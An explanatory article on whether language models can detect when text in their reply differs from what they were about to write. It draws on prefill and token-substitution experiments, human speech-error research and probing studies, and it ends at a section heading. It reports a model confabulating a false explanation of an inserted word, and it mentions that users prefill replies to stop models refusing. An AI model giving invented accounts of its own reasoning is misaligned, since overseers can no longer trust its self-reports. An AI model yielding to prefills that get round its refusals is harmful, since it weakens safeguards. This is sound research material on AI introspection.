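# Can language models detect mismatches between intended and produced output?

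## What does it mean for a language model to produce something it did not intend?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. People often notice when they say a wrong word, sometimes before anyone has heard it. Researchers have begun to test whether a language model can similarly represent what it is about to write and detect when different text appears.

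*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a simple case. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, showed the company's model Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked it to say whatever word came to mind. Instead of letting the model answer, Lindsey filled in its reply with the unrelated word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model answered that it was an accident.

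That answer is correct, but it is hard to interpret, because anyone reading the transcript would guess that "bread" was an accident without knowing what the model had intended to say. It is also not obvious that the model had intended to say anything. That depends on how language models produce text.

### How a model writes

The text in front of a model, its context, reaches the network as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the numbers at every position, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions through a mechanism named attention. The numbers at each layer and position are the model's activations. At the end of the stack, the numbers at the last position yield a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard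 formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. At a temperature of 1, the network's probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest score.

Separate software then picks one token, either by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, or by always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The software adds the token to the end of the context, and the network runs again to produce probabilities for the next one. This repeats for every token in the answer.

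The choice of token happens outside the network. The network outputs probabilities, and the sampling software uses a random number to choose between, for example, "Paris" and "Lyon". The network then receives the chosen token as input, but never the random number. Tokens chosen by the software and tokens typed by a person enter the network in the same form, with nothing to mark their source.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tests models by replacing the word "the" in their output with an unrelated word before the token returns to the network. In one trial, the program inserted "Rowboat" into a model's answer about the number of days in a week. The model apologised and explained that it had meant to write "That's all!", but the token it had produced at that point was "the". This is a confabulation, a plausible but false account of why one said something, and it shows why a model's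 account of its intentions is weak evidence of what they were.

### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token measures how unexpected it was. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token, −ln p. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of its tokens, weighted by their probabilities: H = −Σ p ln p. With natural logarithms, the unit of both is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

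Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, "Lyon" 0.0999 and "bread" 0.0001. The surprisals are then about 0.11 nats for "Paris", 2.3 for "Lyon" and 9.2 for "bread". The entropy is

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.0999 × 2.304 + 0.0001 × 9.210 ≈ 0.33 nats.

The entropy is low because the model is fairly confident. Real vocabularies hold many thousands of tokens, so people often approximate the entropy. Cetoli computed it over the 20 most likely candidates at each step because the software returned only that many by default.

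A token can have a high surprisal even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a user asks for a random number between 1 and 10,000, each number is a single token, and the model gives them all equal probability. Every answer then has a probability of 0.0001 and a surprisal of 9.2 nats, the same as "bread" above. But the entropy is also 9.2 nats, so that surprisal is what one should expect. "Bread" stands out in the first example because its surprisal is nearly thirty times the entropy.

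### Four things "intended output" could mean

Experiments need a measurable definition of intention. The usual definition is functional and assumes nothing about consciousness. A model's intended output is what its internal state indicates it is about to write, before the software picks a token. Lindsey uses "intention" in much the same way, for "a representation of its predicted output". A mismatch is then a difference between the intended output and the text that appears in the context. But "about to write" can mean at least four things.

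The narrowest definition of a model's intended output is the probability distribution just before sampling. Researchers can read this distribution directly, and they can test whether the model detects a departure from it by substituting an unlikely token and observing what follows.

A model might also plan particular words in advance. When writing a rhyming couplet, it could represent the last word of the second line before starting that line. The distribution over the next token would not reveal this, since the planned word is still several tokens away. Researchers have to look for the plan in the activations and then alter it to see whether the later word changes.

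A model can also commit to a topic or an answer while leaving the wording open. For example, it may have settled on Paris but not on whether to write "Paris" or "It's Paris". One test is to predict the eventual answer from activations recorded before the model writes it. Another is to edit the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

In the broadest sense, what a model intends is a goal or a belief, such as an aim to persuade the user or a belief that Paris is the capital. No single token can test for a goal or belief, so researchers infer them from behaviour across many situations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that describing highly capable models as holding beliefs is useful, and that inferred beliefs generally predict a model's outputs better as models become more capable. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception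 Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models' beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model writes something that contradicts a belief it seemed to hold a page earlier, the belief may have changed, in which case there is no mismatch.

In the "bread" experiment, the first three senses are hard to tell apart because the reply is a single word, so the next token, the planned word and the answer are the same. In longer replies they differ. Suppose a model intends to answer "Paris" and gives "It" a probability of 0.05 as the first token. If the software samples "It", the surprisal is about 3 nats, but the reply can still become "It's Paris", which gives the intended answer.

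Software can sample an unlikely token without making an error. With the probabilities above, "Lyon" will come up about one time in ten. It is difficult to call this unintended in the narrowest sense, since the software followed a distribution that included "Lyon". If the activations show that the network had settled on Paris, "Lyon" does depart from a commitment, but if they show that the network was undecided, there was no single intended answer to depart from. Low probability makes a token unexpected, but the token is unintended only if it also breaks some plan or commitment. The distinction may not matter much for "bread", because a network that puts 0.9 on "Paris" and 0.0001 on "bread" has presumably at least ruled out bread. Greedy decoding, which Cetoli used, avoids the question because it always selects the most likely token.

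Philosophers disagree about whether models have intentions in any fuller sense. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the way chatbots work gives strong reasons to deny that they have communicative intentions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that language models meet key requirements of several theories of mental representation.

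### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and set aside errors in choosing goals and making decisions. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls an error a mistake when the action goes as planned but the plan was inadequate. A doctor who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, while one who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula and correctly writes down the result has made a mistake. Both patients may get the wrong dose, but only the first doctor could find the error by comparing the prescription with the intended dose. Norman notes that, in general, checking an action against an intention will not reveal an error in the intention itself.

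The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe draws a related distinction in *Intention* (1957). She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his own list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective writes down butter instead, the mistake is in the detective's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that the source of the error depends on the list's role. *The Content of Practical Knowledge* (Chen, 2021) discusses another of Anscombe's examples, in which a man writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard but no words appear because something is wrong with the chalk. Here, in a phrase Anscombe takes from Theophrastus, "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment". An experimenter who types "bread" into a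 model's reply interferes with the performance as the faulty chalk does.

It is less clear whether a language model's predictions are like the detective's list or the shopper's. During training, the network predicts existing text and is changed when the prediction is wrong, much as a detective corrects his list when it doesn't match what the shopper bought. When the model writes, the software draws tokens from those same predictions, so they work more like the shopper's list. If "bread" turns up where the network predicted "Paris", the model could accept the surprise and carry on, as a forecaster would, or go back and fix the text, as someone with a plan would have reason to do.

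Detecting a mismatch is also different from detecting a falsehood, as the capital of France shows:

| About to write | Text that appears | True? | Mismatch? | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Yes | No | None |
| Paris | Lyon | No | Yes | Slip |
| Lyon | Lyon | No | No | Mistake |
| Lyon | Paris | Yes | Yes | Slip that happens to give the right answer |

A model may object to "Lyon" only because it contradicts the geography the model has learned. It could object to an error in a textbook for the same reason, which requires no access to what it was about to write. Inserting false statements into a model's answer therefore cannot, on its own, show that the model detects mismatches between intended and produced output. Lindsey's question avoids this problem because a word that comes to mind cannot be factually wrong.

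Whether a mismatch is detected also depends on the level at which intention and output are compared. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and who kept repeating the request through several rounds of confusion. On Norman's account, the process monitoring the driver's speech checked that "window" came out properly but could not detect that it was the wrong word. Similarly, each token a language model produces might be likely given the tokens before it, while the answer as a whole drifts away from the one the network had settled on.

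### Prefills, activation steering and the KV cache

A prefill is text that someone else puts in the model's turn, which the model then continues as if it had written it. The word "bread" was a prefill. Users sometimes prefill the start of a reply to keep a model from refusing, and Lindsey notes that developers train models to resist this. A model may therefore tend to disown odd text in its turn, regardless of what it had been about to write.

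A prefill leaves the activations before it unchanged, since each position in the network draws only on itself and earlier positions. Just before the prefilled word "bread", the network still computes the same next-token probabilities as it would if it were going to answer. No token is sampled from these probabilities, but they give a definite meaning to "what the model would have said".

Activation steering leaves the existing text unchanged and adds a chosen direction to the model's activations to change what the model represents or writes. If h is the list of activations at some layer and position, steering replaces it with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Concept injection is steering with a vector for a known concept, so researchers can check a model's report about its internal state against the concept they added. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded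 the activations at the end of a prompt that asked the model to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own word when Lindsey added the "bread" vector while the model processed the original sentence.

For this to work, the model must be able to access its earlier activations when it processes the later question, which it does through attention. At each layer, the network computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that position, and the value is the information they receive from it. The software stores these keys and values in the KV cache so that the network doesn't have to recompute them at every step. When the model is asked whether it meant to say "bread", it can attend to the cached entries for the tokens before that word. "Bread" did not influence those entries,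 so they may contain traces of what the model was going to write, although the cache does not include the final probabilities.

The model thus has two possible ways to answer, as Lindsey points out. It can infer from the sentence alone what it would probably have said, much as an outside reader would, or it can draw on the stored traces. Either way, it may reply that "bread" was an accident. To find out which method the model used, an experimenter has to change the traces while keeping the words the same.

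## How do people notice errors in their own speech?

A speaker who says a wrong word and then corrects it may have heard the error, as any listener could, or may have detected it internally, through some trace of how they planned the word. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much each route contributes and how the internal one works.

*Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production* (Teghipco, Okada and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that people get about 99.9% of their words right while producing roughly five syllables a second. *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans* (Burgess and Nozari, 2022) reports that speakers usually repair 50 to 65% of their spoken slips in recorded speech.

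Most theories divide speaking into stages. To name a picture of a cat, a person recognises the animal, picks the word "cat", assembles its sounds and moves the tongue, lips and jaw. Errors can occur at any stage. A person who says "dog" has picked the wrong word, which psychologists call a semantic error. If they say "gat" instead, they have picked the right word but either assembled the wrong sounds (a phonological error) or moved the mouth incorrectly (an articulation error).

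### The perceptual loop

The best-known theory grew out of 959 repairs, or corrections, that people made spontaneously while talking, which Levelt (1983) analysed in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*. The recordings came from an experiment with a different purpose, in which 53 people described patterns of coloured dots joined by horizontal or vertical lines (Levelt, 1984). They made about one repair for every three patterns. One speaker said "v-horizontal", apparently starting on "vertical" and switching after a single sound.

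A repair typically has three phases. The speaker notices trouble and stops, pauses or says something like "uh", and then gives the corrected version. Levelt concluded that speakers stop promptly once they notice trouble, although they tend to finish a word if it is correct. They also notice trouble more reliably towards the end of a phrase.

A recording shows when a speaker stopped, but the speaker may have noticed the problem earlier. In *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking*, Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey (2008) examined 448 repairs and concluded that speakers carry on until they have a correction ready rather than stopping at once. In *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, Nooteboom and Quené (2019) elicited errors with tongue twisters and found more cases than expected with no gap between stopping and correcting. In those cases, the speaker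 must have had the correction ready before stopping.

According to Levelt's perceptual loop theory, speakers check their own speech with the system they use to understand other people. The speaker forms a message, chooses words for it and assembles their sounds into a plan. Before the speaker says anything aloud, the comprehension system interprets this plan as inner speech. The speaker compares the interpretation with the intended message, and also checks it for grammar and for fit with the conversation. If they notice a problem, they stop. If they miss an error at this stage, they can still catch it when they hear themselves speak.

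The theory needs no separate mechanism for detecting errors, because speakers use the same abilities that let them follow a conversation. It also explains how speakers who listen to their inner speech can notice that a sentence is vague or ambiguous as well as wrong, since listeners can do the same. Its drawback is that the loop receives only the finished plan. If someone picks "dog" instead of "cat", the loop cannot detect the mistake until they have assembled the sounds of "dog".

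Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, defends a more detailed version and has built it into a computer model of word production. In the model, the sounds a speaker selects also activate the matching sounds on the comprehension side, and simple if-then rules compare the two sides at each level. If the speaker selected the concept of a cat and the comprehension side recognises "dog", a rule registers the mismatch. *Modeling Interactions between Speech Production and Perception* (Kröger, Crawford and colleagues, 2016) implements a related scheme with about 500,000 simulated neurons. When the researchers forced "duck" and "raven" to be active together, the difference between the production and perception pathways triggered a command to halt.

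### Catching an error before hearing it

To stop at an error they hear, speakers have to hear the word, recognise it and then stop talking. Some interruptions come too soon for that. Roelofs cites delays as short as 100 to 150 milliseconds between the error and the interruption. The timing data come from *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* (Blackmer and Mitton, 1991), which measured 1,525 repairs in conversation.

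Lackner and Tuller elicited speech errors with and without noise loud enough to mask the speakers' voices. Speakers still noticed errors under the noise, and did so faster than without it, which suggests that monitoring speech internally is quicker than listening to one's own voice. But Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor*, points out that people still hear themselves through the bones of the skull, and that the noise makes them talk louder, more slowly and at a different pitch.

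Motley, Camden and Baars (1982) looked for errors that people suppress before saying them. They used pairs of words that speakers are prone to mix up by swapping the opening sounds. The swap turns "mad back" into the harmless "bad mack", but "hit shed" produces a swear word. Speakers made fewer swaps that produced swear words, but their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, rose more on those pairs. The natural explanation is that they formed the swear word internally, reacted to it and held it back. Some may instead have reacted to a pair because it resembled a swear word, without ever planning to say one.

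Teghipco and colleagues studied the same idea with brain scans. Their 34 participants recited tongue twisters such as "full bud buck fun", either mouthing the words silently or only imagining them, and reported after each one whether they had made an error. In the trials with no reported error, tongue twisters likely to cause slips into swear words produced more activity in the left posterior middle temporal gyrus, a region involved in processing words, than those likely to cause slips into ordinary words. The researchers take this as a sign that people had made errors internally and corrected them.

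That conclusion is tentative because it relies on participants to report their own errors, and swear words might activate the region for other reasons. An earlier, smaller study found a hint of the same effect with tongue twisters that tended to cause slips into nonsense words, which should also be easy to catch, but Teghipco and colleagues did not find it.

People may not correct many errors before they start to say them. Nooteboom and Quené found that after noticing an error internally, speakers need longer to stop themselves than to start the wrong word. They therefore usually say the beginning of the error aloud, like the "v" in "v-horizontal".

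These experiments support some inside route but don't identify it. One result does point to the comprehension system. How quickly people recognise a spoken word depends on its uniqueness point, the sound at which it differs from all other words in the language. Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt showed people pictures and asked them to press a button if the name contained a certain sound, without saying the name. Reaction times depended on how far the sound was from the uniqueness point. When people named the pictures aloud, the uniqueness point did not affect how quickly they spoke. So people can apply the comprehension system to inner speech, at least when they are silent. It is less clear whether they do so while talking.

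### Conflict between candidate words

An older idea was to place a checker inside the production system, at one stage or at every stage. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) traces several versions of it. But a checker needs access to the right answer, and if the right word is already available at that stage, it is hard to see why the speaker didn't say it.

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz avoided this problem in 2011 by proposing a monitor that doesn't need the right answer. Their model of word production is a network with layers for meanings, words and sounds. A picture of a cat activates features such as "animal" and "feline". Activation spreads from these to the word "cat", but some also reaches "dog", because dogs are animals too. After a fixed time the network selects the most active word, which is normally "cat" by a wide margin. Conflict is the closeness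 in activation between competing words. When "cat" and "dog" are close, an error is more likely, because random noise could have put either one ahead.

Burgess and Nozari measure it as

conflict = ln(1 / |A(cat) − A(dog)|)

where A is a word's activation at the moment of selection. Suppose "cat" has an activation of 0.060 and "dog" 0.020. The difference is 0.040 and the conflict is ln 25, or about 3.2. If "cat" has 0.036 and "dog" 0.041, the difference is only 0.005 and the conflict is ln 200, or about 5.3. In the second case the network says "dog", and the high conflict gives a warning. But the conflict would be just as high with the two numbers exchanged, when the network would correctly say "cat". The measure gives the odds of an error and does not identify the word that should have come out. Nozari compares it to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire without any knowledge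 of what a fire is.

A monitor of this kind needs a threshold. Burgess and Nozari tested such a monitor in a simulation that also makes repairs. The network answers at step 20, continues processing, and checks at step 25 whether the same word is still the strongest candidate. If a different word is now stronger, the network replaces its answer. This works because the noise tends to average out over time, so the right word often becomes the strongest. The check repaired 76% of errors but also replaced 1.8% of correct answers.

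At a false alarm rate of 1.8%, the check spoils more words than it repairs, because correct words vastly outnumber errors. If the network produces 10,000 words and gets 200 wrong, which is near the simulated error rate, the check repairs 152 errors and spoils 176 correct words. Burgess and Nozari therefore allowed a repair only when conflict exceeded 4.25, which corresponds to an activation difference below about 0.014. This lowered the repair rate to 62%, close to the human range, and the false alarm rate to 0.7%. In the same 10,000 words, the check would then repair 124 errors and spoil about 69 correct words.

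The simple version still fails to reproduce one pattern in how people repair their errors. Burgess and Nozari tested it against an experiment in which people watched cartoons and described them in sentences such as "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window". People made more errors on the second noun than on the first, and also repaired a larger share of them. The simulation repaired a slightly smaller share on the second noun, 59% against 62% on the first. Burgess and Nozari then added a loop that keeps a running average of conflict and strengthens the input to the network when the average is high, roughly as a person might concentrate harder on a difficult part of the sentence.

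Conflict monitoring and Levelt's perceptual loop predict different results for bilingual speakers. Switching between languages increases competition between words, so people should catch more of their errors after a switch if they detect them through conflict. Switching also makes comprehension harder, so they should catch fewer if they rely on the perceptual loop. In *Bilingual language interference initiates error detection*, Declerck, Lemhöfer and Grainger compared how often speakers repaired words they had accidentally said in the wrong language, and the results favoured the conflict account.

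### Predicting how a word will sound

Research on movement suggests another way to detect errors early. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it can also send a duplicate, called an efference copy, to a forward model, a system that predicts what the movement will sound and feel like. A difference between the prediction and the result shows that something has gone wrong and how to adjust the movement.

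Nozari describes DIVA, the most detailed version for speech. Planning a word sets a target for its sound. When the actual sound arrives, the model computes how it differs from the target, converts that difference from sound into movement, scales it and adds it to the command going to the vocal tract. It does the same with the feel of the tongue and lips.

There is good evidence that people predict how their speech will sound and compare the prediction with what they hear. When experimenters shift the pitch or vowels of a speaker's voice in headphones, the speaker compensates in the opposite direction. The auditory cortex also responds less to a person's own voice when it is unaltered than when it is distorted, which suggests that the brain anticipates the sound. Teghipco and colleagues found more activity in the auditory cortex when people silently mouthed tongue twisters than when they imagined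 saying them, although neither task produced audible speech. A prediction generated by the motor commands would explain this difference.

DIVA needs some movement before it has anything to compare, so it cannot explain errors that people catch before moving. Hickok (2012) added an internal route. In his model, choosing the word "cat" activates both a motor plan and a target for the sound, and the motor plan then inhibits the target that matches it. A correct plan therefore suppresses the target for "cat", but a plan for "gat" inhibits the wrong target and leaves "cat" active. This leftover activity is the error signal, and it can arise before the speaker makes any sound.

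Pickering and Garrod (2013) extended forward models to every level of speaking, including the choice of words and grammar. Nozari objects that the comparison requires two separate representations. Motor plans and sounds are different, so the brain can check one against the other. But she knows of no evidence that people have two vocabularies, one for speaking and one for understanding. If the brain holds a single entry for "cat", it has no second entry to check it against.

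### Aphasia and the dispute of 2020

If people catch their own speech errors through comprehension, as the perceptual loop theory holds, then people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, should be poor at catching their errors when they understand speech poorly. *Is comprehension necessary for error detection* (Nozari, 2011) found no significant correlation between comprehension and error detection in a sample of aphasic patients. Error detection correlated strongly with how well the patients' speech production systems worked, as estimated from the network model.

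Across the 29 patients, the strength of the connections between meanings and words predicted how well a patient caught semantic errors, but not phonological ones. The strength of the connections between words and sounds predicted only how well a patient caught phonological errors. Conflict monitoring explains this well, because when damage weakens a set of connections, the candidates at that stage have similar activation even when the patient gets the word right, so conflict no longer distinguishes errors from correct answers.

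Roelofs replied that under his theory too, comprehension and monitoring can be impaired separately. Monitoring also requires a comparison, which damage could impair while sparing comprehension. He cites a patient who understood speech well but monitored poorly, and whose monitoring improved with therapy while naming did not. People can also monitor their speech despite poor comprehension if damage affects the processing of sounds from outside but leaves inner speech intact. One woman could hardly identify a cow mooing or a familiar tune, but she could pick out pictures whose names rhymed, and she still monitored her speech. However, *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* reports that a patient with this kind of deafness for meaning caught phonological errors and missed semantic ones.

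Roelofs also questioned the data, noting that a different study, of 48 patients, did find a correlation between comprehension and monitoring, and that a patient who says "dog … no" may have noticed the error by hearing themselves say "dog". Nozari answered that a monitor with access only to the finished word would not produce such a specific link between each type of error and the matching part of the production system. The link for semantic errors appeared again in 62 children.

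In another study that Nozari cites, patients said "no" to a word without offering a replacement for 38% of semantic errors but only 8% of phonological ones. Somebody who knows that "dog" is wrong but can't find "cat" seems to have detected an error without having the target word. Conversely, a patient trying to say "igloo" worked towards it through a series of near misses, said it correctly, and then kept correcting himself without recognising that he had reached the right word.

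Roelofs's defence is sound in principle, but if the theory allows both good comprehension with poor monitoring and poor comprehension with good monitoring, the overall correlation between the two in patients no longer tests it. The link between particular errors and particular connections is harder for him to explain.

Roelofs and Nozari also disagreed about whether speakers can listen to their inner speech while talking. Critics of the perceptual loop say this would be like hearing a constant echo. In a study by Wheeldon and Levelt, people managed to detect sounds in their inner speech while counting aloud, which Roelofs takes as proof that speakers can do both at once. Nozari notes that counting slowed their detection of a word's first sounds by an average of 62 milliseconds, even though counting takes little thought. In his reply, *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring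 in Speaking*, Roelofs (2020) accepts the interference but says the question is whether people can listen to inner speech while talking at all.

Nozari and Roelofs also disagreed about awareness. Nozari reports experiments in which people typed words from dictation and were unaware of 10 to 20% of the errors they corrected. An early error signal in the brain's electrical activity, the error-related negativity, appeared whether or not they were aware of the error, while a later signal appeared only when they were. She concludes that monitoring cannot depend on conscious checking, as it does in Levelt's version of the comprehension-based theory. Roelofs replies that a theory counts as comprehension-based if it uses the comprehension system, and that conscious checking is optional. This answers the objection to his own model, but it drops Levelt's requirement that checking be conscious.

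Roelofs in turn challenged the evidence that the brain monitors conflict. Several studies found a smaller error-related negativity when conflict was higher, the opposite of what he thinks the theory predicts. Nozari objected that one of these studies measured conflict by multiplying the activations of the two responses. That product is 0.09 whether the activations are tied at 0.3 or far apart at 0.1 and 0.9. She also argued that researchers do not yet understand these brain signals in speech well enough to use them to decide between theories.

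Much of the disagreement between Roelofs and Nozari is about simplicity. Both accept that people use comprehension to monitor what they say aloud. Roelofs thinks the simplest assumption is that people monitor inner speech the same way, while Nozari expects several monitors, just as people keep their balance using vision, the inner ear and the sense of where their limbs are. Later data have not settled the matter. *Cortico-Cerebellar Monitoring of Speech Sequence Production* points out that studies of internal monitoring have mostly examined meaning and word choice, while studies of external monitoring have also included errors of movement. A difference between the two might therefore reflect the kind of error rather than whether people caught it internally or externally.

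### Hearing oneself say a different word

All three theories allow that speakers usually have something definite in mind to say. *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) tested the alternative that speakers often have only a rough intention and learn exactly what they said by listening. In the experiment, people said one word but heard themselves saying another.

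The participants, all native Swedish speakers, took a Stroop test. They saw 250 colour words, one after another, and had to name the colour of the letters while ignoring the word. If the word "green" appeared in grey letters, the correct answer was "grey". Participants heard their own voices through headphones built into ear defenders, at 8 to 10 decibels above normal speaking level to cover any sound that leaked in. During the test, an experimenter in another room recorded them saying the similar-sounding Swedish words "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green).

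On four later trials, the software waited for the participant to start saying one of these words, blocked that word from the headphones and played the recording of the other. Someone who correctly said "grey" would hear "green" in their own voice, which was the word on the screen and thus a typical Stroop mistake. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. It also appeared after four trials without an exchange. At the end, the experimenter asked participants increasingly specific questions, then revealed the trick and asked if they had noticed it.

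After excluding five people because of technical problems, the researchers had 78 participants and 284 usable exchanges. They dropped every exchange after a participant's first detection, since by then the participant was on the alert, which left 155. In 92 of these, the timing of the recording matched the participant's voice to within a narrow window the researchers had chosen in advance. Participants detected 32% of these 92 exchanges, and few of them were certain about it. When the timing was worse, they detected about 56%.

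The answers to "What did you say?" are the most striking part. Across all timings, participants failed to notice 91 exchanges:

| What the participant did | Number of exchanges |
|---|---|
| Reported the inserted word | 35 |
| Spontaneously corrected the supposed error, for example with "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Reported the word they had really said, but later described this as a correction | 27 |
| Gave no clear evidence either way | 14 |

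Participants accepted the inserted word as their own in 77 of the 91 cases (85%), even though they had felt their mouths form a different word. In ordinary trials, they answered the same question correctly 99.4% of the time.

Lind and colleagues argue that speakers who had a clear intention and a working way to compare it with what they said should have noticed the mismatch at once. They conclude that hearing our own voice helps us specify what we have said, and can override other evidence. A companion paper, *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014), calls this the self-comprehension hypothesis.

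The percentages can mislead because the researchers dropped everything after a participant's first detection, so each person could contribute at most one detected exchange but up to four undetected ones. The 64 detections therefore came from 64 of the 78 participants, although many of them felt only vague confusion or mentioned a suspicion after learning of the trick. The 85% also includes 27 cases that depend on what participants said in the interview. Without those, clear acceptance of a word they never said falls to 50 of 91 exchanges, or 55%, which is still high.

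Meekings and colleagues objected in a 2015 commentary that emphasised the roles of attention and sensory information in speech production. The experiment's design partly supports their objection. The loud headphones favoured hearing over the feel of the mouth, the two words begin with the same sounds, and the inserted word was the error that the test encourages. A speaker might have had a clear intention and compared it correctly with what they heard, but concluded that they had slipped because that unusually loud and believable signal was false.

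In their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) present the experiment as a test between theories in which a clear intention serves as the benchmark and theories in which speakers use what they hear to work out their meaning. But participants who said "I mean grey" evidently still knew which answer they had been aiming for and were mistaken about which word had come out. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people learn what they have said than about whether they had an intention beforehand. Lind and colleagues themselves expect people to reject an inserted word that makes no sense, such as "mat" when they are naming a picture of a cat.

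Part of a person can also register a mismatch that the person does not report. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, Logan and Crump secretly corrected some of the errors that typists made and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. The typists took credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors, so their reports matched the screen. But their typing slowed down after errors that the computer had corrected, and did not slow down after errors that it had inserted. Lind and colleagues had no comparable measure, so their participants may have registered the exchange without reporting it.

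### What a monitor needs

On most of these theories, a monitor needs a target, a signal of what the speaker produced, and a way to compare them. The theories fill these roles differently:

| Theory | Target | Signal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loop | The intended message | Inner speech, then audible speech, as the comprehension system interprets it | Whether the interpretation matches the message |
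| Forward models | The expected sound and feel of the word | The actual sound and feel, or the motor plan before any movement | How far the two differ |
| Conflict monitoring | No separate target | The activations of competing words | How close the leading candidates are |

With a separate target, a speaker can know both that something went wrong and what should have come out. Conflict monitoring doesn't need a separate target, but it misses any error that the production system makes decisively. If "dog" wrongly wins by a wide margin, conflict is low and the monitor detects no error. It would also miss a word that someone else inserted after selection, unless the speaker had already been undecided.

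Nozari describes a compromise in which the production system's earlier state serves as the target. If "cat" is more active than "dog" at one moment and less active shortly afterwards, the reversal suggests an error. This method requires some record of the earlier activations, but no second vocabulary. In a language model, the KV cache might supply that record.

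## Do language models settle on an output before producing it?

A record of earlier activations is useful to a monitor only if those activations indicate what the model was going to write. Language models learn to predict the next token, so a model could in principle write a poem without representing any word beyond the next one. Many models represent later words, or properties of the whole answer, but researchers disagree about how often this amounts to a plan.

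Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Researchers can sometimes decode a later word from earlier activations, but this shows only that the activations contain information about the word. If changing those activations also changes the word, the model uses that information. To detect a mismatch, the information must also still be available after the text appears, in a form the model can compare with the text.

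### Reading an answer from the prompt

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from a larger model's activations. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues used probes and related methods to recover tokens beyond the next one, though they did not describe this as planning. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu and colleagues tested two explanations for why activations would contain such information. The first is pre-caching, in which a model computes something now because it will help later. The second is breadcrumbs, in which the helpful information is a by-product of predicting the next token.

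This difference may not matter much for detecting mismatches, since a by-product could also serve as a target. Later studies have mostly examined how much of the answer the information covers and whether the model uses it.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict six properties of the whole answer. The properties were its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal that would appear in a story, the option the model would pick in a multiple-choice question after first explaining its reasoning, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement accurately. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

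The probes beat chance on all six properties, even when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Within each model family, larger models gave better results on the properties compared. For the animal and for correctness, probe accuracy was high at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model begins with a broad plan, then writes more locally, and that the accumulated text finally makes the outcome clear.

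But a probe can predict a model's output even if the model hasn't planned it. The length of an answer depends heavily on the question, so a probe that predicts length may only be detecting that a question about the importance of oceans calls for several paragraphs. Similarly, a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may only be detecting that the question is hard. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, although the task requires no planning.

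Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the animal experiment. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, their probe had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) between 0.6 and 0.7, while guessing among the four animals would give about 0.25. They then tried activation patching, which replaces activations from one prompt with those from another. If the last token of the prompt held the choice of animal, patching in that token's activations from a prompt that led to a fox should have produced a fox. Patching transferred the animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and usually the animal did not change at all.

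This is good evidence that the models did not rely on the last token alone. They may still have made a choice, because the patch left the earlier tokens unchanged and the models could still attend to them. Hanna and Ameisen give a further reason for doubt: nothing in the stories prepares for the animal. One introduces "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

### Planning a rhyme

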